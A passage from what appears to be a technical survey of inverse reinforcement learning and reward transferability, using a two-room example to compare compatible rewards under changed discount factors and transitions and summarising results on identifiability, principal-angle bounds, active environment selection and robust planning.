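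For the rival reward, Φ is 0 in A and −2 in B, so raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 adds a penalty of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for heading for B. This explains the gap we found earlier between log-odds of 0.9 under the true reward and 0.1 under the rival. The next table shows the probability of heading for B predicted by several rewards that all fit the expert's behaviour at γ = 0.5.

| Reward | γ' = 0 | γ' = 0.5 | γ' = 0.9 | Best room at γ' = 0.9 |
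|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.711 | B |
| Least-squares reward | 0.599 | 0.622 | 0.641 | B |
| log π(a\|s) | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.622 | B |
| Rival reward | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.525 | B |
| 2 or 4 in A, 1 or −1 in B | 0.881 | 0.622 | 0.332 | A |

Using log π as the reward gives the same predictions here as copying the old policy. The rival reward does worse, because it predicts that a more patient expert will head for B less often, when the expert actually does so more often.

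A robot can still plan correctly with the rival reward, because going to B is optimal under it at every discount factor below 1. It is wrong only about how often a soft-optimal person will go there. The reward in the last row fails for both planning and prediction. At γ' = 0.9, an agent that optimises it stays in A forever and earns nothing under the true reward, while an agent that starts in A and moves to B earns 9.

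Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Suppose that shaping leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, as it does in all three standard models, and that actions have some effect on where the agent goes. Then for any change in the discount factor, however small, some compatible rewards are at the maximum STARC distance of 1 from each other in the new setting. For example, the earlier reward, which gives 50.5 for heading for B and a penalty of 100 for every step that begins in B, fits the two-room expert at γ = 0.5 but favours A at γ' = 0.51.

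Such a large reward may be easy to rule out. If the observer knows that every reward lies between −1 and 1, all the compatible rewards favour B at γ' = 0.9 and predict that the expert heads there with probability between 0.525 and 0.763. The rival reward gives the lower end of this range. This bound is enough to choose the right room here, although it does not identify the reward.

### New transitions

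Changing the transitions can cause larger prediction errors than changing the discount factor. Suppose γ stays at 0.5 but someone swaps the effects of "stay" and "switch", as in the earlier rewiring example. The expert still heads for B with probability 0.622. Under the rival reward, "switch" in A still gives a reward of 1, but it now keeps the agent in A. The predicted probability of heading for B falls to 0.182, and the best plan is to stay in A. Copying the old policy would give a probability of 0.378, which is also wrong but closer to the expert's. Knowing that rewards lie between −1 and 1 doesn't help much, because the compatible rewards still allow any probability from 0.182 to 0.763.

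The problem becomes worse if the reward may depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any state and action whose transition probabilities change, a compatible reward can then have any average in the new environment. The proof uses two equations for each such state and action. One fixes the average reward under the old transition probabilities, and the other sets the average under the new ones to any chosen value. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

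For example, suppose the original switch in room A always works but the new one fails 1% of the time. The observer has never seen a switch fail, so a reward of −1,000 for a failure fits the old recordings perfectly. In the new environment, this penalty would lower the average reward for trying to leave by 10, and the expert would almost never try. Skalse and Abate conclude that even a tiny change in transitions can put two compatible rewards at the maximum distance from each other.

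Skalse and colleagues note that their result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. For a soft-optimal expert with a reward of the form r(s,a), the error depends only on the potential and on how much the transitions change. Suppose both actions in the two rooms have the opposite effect 1% of the time. The expert then heads for B with probability 0.620 under the true reward and 0.625 under the rival reward. The rival reward therefore predicts behaviour almost correctly after this small change, although it predicts badly after the rewiring.

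### When transfer has to be exact

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study inverse reinforcement learning with entropy and similar penalties. They prove that all compatible rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour under every small change in the transitions and every change in the limits on behaviour if and only if the observer has identified the reward up to a constant.

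The error term from the discount factor example shows why anything less fails. Suppose an inferred reward differs from the true one by a non-constant potential Φ. Suppose also that the new environment changes one action in one state, so that it leads slightly more often to the state where Φ is highest (or lowest, if the action already always leads to the highest). The error term is then nonzero for that action and zero for all the others.

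Shaping with some other potential Ψ can't produce the same change in the reward. In every state, the expert has at least one action whose transitions haven't changed, so Ψ would have to satisfy Ψ(s) = γE[Ψ(s')|s,a] for that action. Because γ is below 1, only Ψ = 0 does. The inferred reward therefore predicts a different policy in the new environment than the true reward does, however small the change was.

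Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested transfer in a 36-cell grid, using the expert's exact behaviour so that there was no sampling error. The reward was 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere, and safety rules limited the expert to spending 2% of its discounted time in each of two other areas. They inferred rewards with and without knowledge of these rules, and then removed the rules:

| Information used | Loss with the rules | Loss without the rules |
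|---|---|---|
| Rules known, reward only in the 20 boundary cells | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Rules known, reward possible in any cell | Almost zero | 0.0017 |
| Rules ignored, reward possible in any cell | 0.010 | 0.59 |

Only the first set of assumptions makes the reward unique. The last method modelled the expert's caution as a dislike of the restricted areas. The resulting reward worked fairly well while the rules applied, but led to a poor policy once they were gone.

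### Why angles replace a yes-or-no condition

With finitely many demonstrations, passing the rank test for two experts does not guarantee good transfer. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows this in an environment with two states, two actions and γ = 0.9. The true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other.

In the first recorded environment, actions have no effect. In the second, one action in one state changes the transition probabilities by a small amount β. The two environments pass the rank test for every β above zero. But when β is tiny, both experts choose almost at random, so a reward with the opposite sign also explains their behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter more, a policy trained on this reversed reward loses about 4.81 in total discounted reward and entropy.

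The paper therefore replaces exact transfer with a tolerance. An inferred reward is ε-transferable to a set of environments if the soft-optimal policy for it loses at most ε under the true reward in each of them. Suppose that under the inferred reward, each of the two experts falls short of the best possible behaviour by at most ε̂. The inferred reward is then ε-transferable to all transition laws, with

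ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

Here θ₂ is the second principal angle between the two experts' sets of compatible rewards. The constants η and σ convert between errors in the reward and losses from behaviour. The proof has three steps:

- An expert's shortfall of ε̂ means that the inferred reward is within √(2ε̂/σ) of that expert's compatible set.
- A reward this close to both sets can be at most √(2ε̂/σ)/sin(θ₂/2) from the true reward, up to a constant.
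- A reward error of size x causes a loss of at most x²/(2η) in any environment.

The rank test checks only whether θ₂ is above zero. The formula also shows how accurately the inferred reward must explain the experts' behaviour when θ₂ is small.

The theorem's constants can be very large. For the original and rewired two-room environments, θ₂ is about 53 degrees. With rewards between −1 and 1, λ = 1 and an equal chance of starting in either room, the paper's explicit bound for entropy allows a loss of about 4.5 million times ε̂ in a new environment. The bound also grows exponentially as the temperature falls. According to the paper, the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. The theorem therefore proves that approximate transfer is possible but doesn't give a realistic estimate of how much data it takes.

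A second theorem covers a single expert. If the set of possible rewards is bounded, a reward inferred in one environment transfers approximately to another when the largest principal angle between the two environments is small. For the two rooms with 1% slips, this angle is less than half a degree. The theorem is consistent with Skalse and Abate's results because their examples allow arbitrarily large rewards and their distance ignores scale.

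Another experiment in the paper tested the theory in a windy grid. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The inferred reward was then tested in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with still air and shifted controls. Each expert supplied between 1,000 and 1,000,000 recordings. Stronger winds made the two experts' environments more different, which increased θ₂ and improved transfer to both test environments.

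### Choosing where to watch the expert

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the learner choose which environments from a fixed list to record the expert in. The learner first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the environment that would give the most information about the parts of the reward it has estimated least precisely. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner is given the expert's temperature and the transitions.

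After the first phase, the worst loss across the listed environments shrinks in proportion to one over the number of recordings, up to logarithmic factors. For an environment not on the list, the bound has a second term, which measures how much behaviour there depends on aspects of the reward that no listed environment reveals. More recordings from the same list can't reduce this term. If the list contained only the original two rooms, the difference between the true and rival rewards would be one of these aspects.

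The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. In the most varied condition, each method learned from 100 recordings, and the researchers measured its worst loss over 1,000 new transition laws:

| Method | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| Active choice from 10 environments, without the first phase | 0.126 |
| Each of the 10 environments in turn | 0.196 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 0.200 |
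| IRL in one environment | 0.244 |

As with the rival reward in the two rooms, a reward inferred in one environment transferred worse than a copied policy. With more environments, the inferred reward transferred better than the copied policy, but only slightly unless the learner chose the environments well.

In a second experiment with 100 mazes, active choice needed 20 recordings to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random there, which showed that no square it could reach was more rewarding than the others.

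### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

Sometimes the observer can record the expert in only one environment but has ordinary transition data from the new one. Hao and colleagues study this case, assuming that the two environments share a reward but may differ in their transitions, discount factor and temperature. They use an anchor assumption to select one compatible reward.

The obvious approach is to estimate the reward from the expert's recordings and then plan with it, but any error in the estimate carries directly into the plan. Hao and colleagues' coupled minimax method solves the Bellman equations for both environments together. It is called "minimax" because it chooses value functions to minimize the violations of these equations, while an opposing function is chosen to maximize them.

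To see why solving them together helps, suppose that an observer of the two rooms uses staying as the anchor action and overestimates its Q value in B by 0.1. With γ = 0.5, this error leaves a residual of −0.05 in its Bellman equation. Dividing by 1 − 0.5 gives −0.1, the correction required. The coupled equations make this correction automatically, so to a first approximation, a poor fit in the first environment no longer affects the plan for the second, although errors in the estimated transitions still do.

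The guarantee requires the expert to be soft-optimal, and the main analysis assumes that the observer knows the expert's policy exactly. The candidate functions must include the true ones, and the data must cover the relevant states and actions. In particular, the expert's recordings must cover what the best policy would do in the new environment. Under these conditions, the bound on the policy's loss is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data from both environments.

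Hao and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. They had 2,500 simulated patients from the first environment and 25,000 from the second. At the lowest temperature they tried, the coupled method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The resulting policy's loss fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so the more accurate values made little difference to the treatment decisions.

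Neither method can correct a false anchor. If the observer wrongly assumes that staying earns 0 in both rooms, both converge to the rival reward and its wrong predictions, however much data they have.

### Planning for every compatible reward

Another option is to train a policy on a set of candidate rewards instead of choosing one. Zhou and Li (2024) do this in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using rewards under which the expert does well. An adversary searches the set for the reward under which the policy falls furthest short of the best alternative policy, and the policy learns to reduce that shortfall. Their guarantees require the set to contain at least one reward that ranks acceptable policies above unacceptable ones.

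In the rewired two-room environment, suppose that the candidates are the true reward and the rival reward, and that an agent in A must commit to one room. Staying in A loses 1 under the true reward, and moving to B loses 3 under the rival reward. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss therefore stays in A with probability 0.75, although B is better under the true reward. This method gives more weight to avoiding the larger loss, regardless of how likely each reward is to be the true one.
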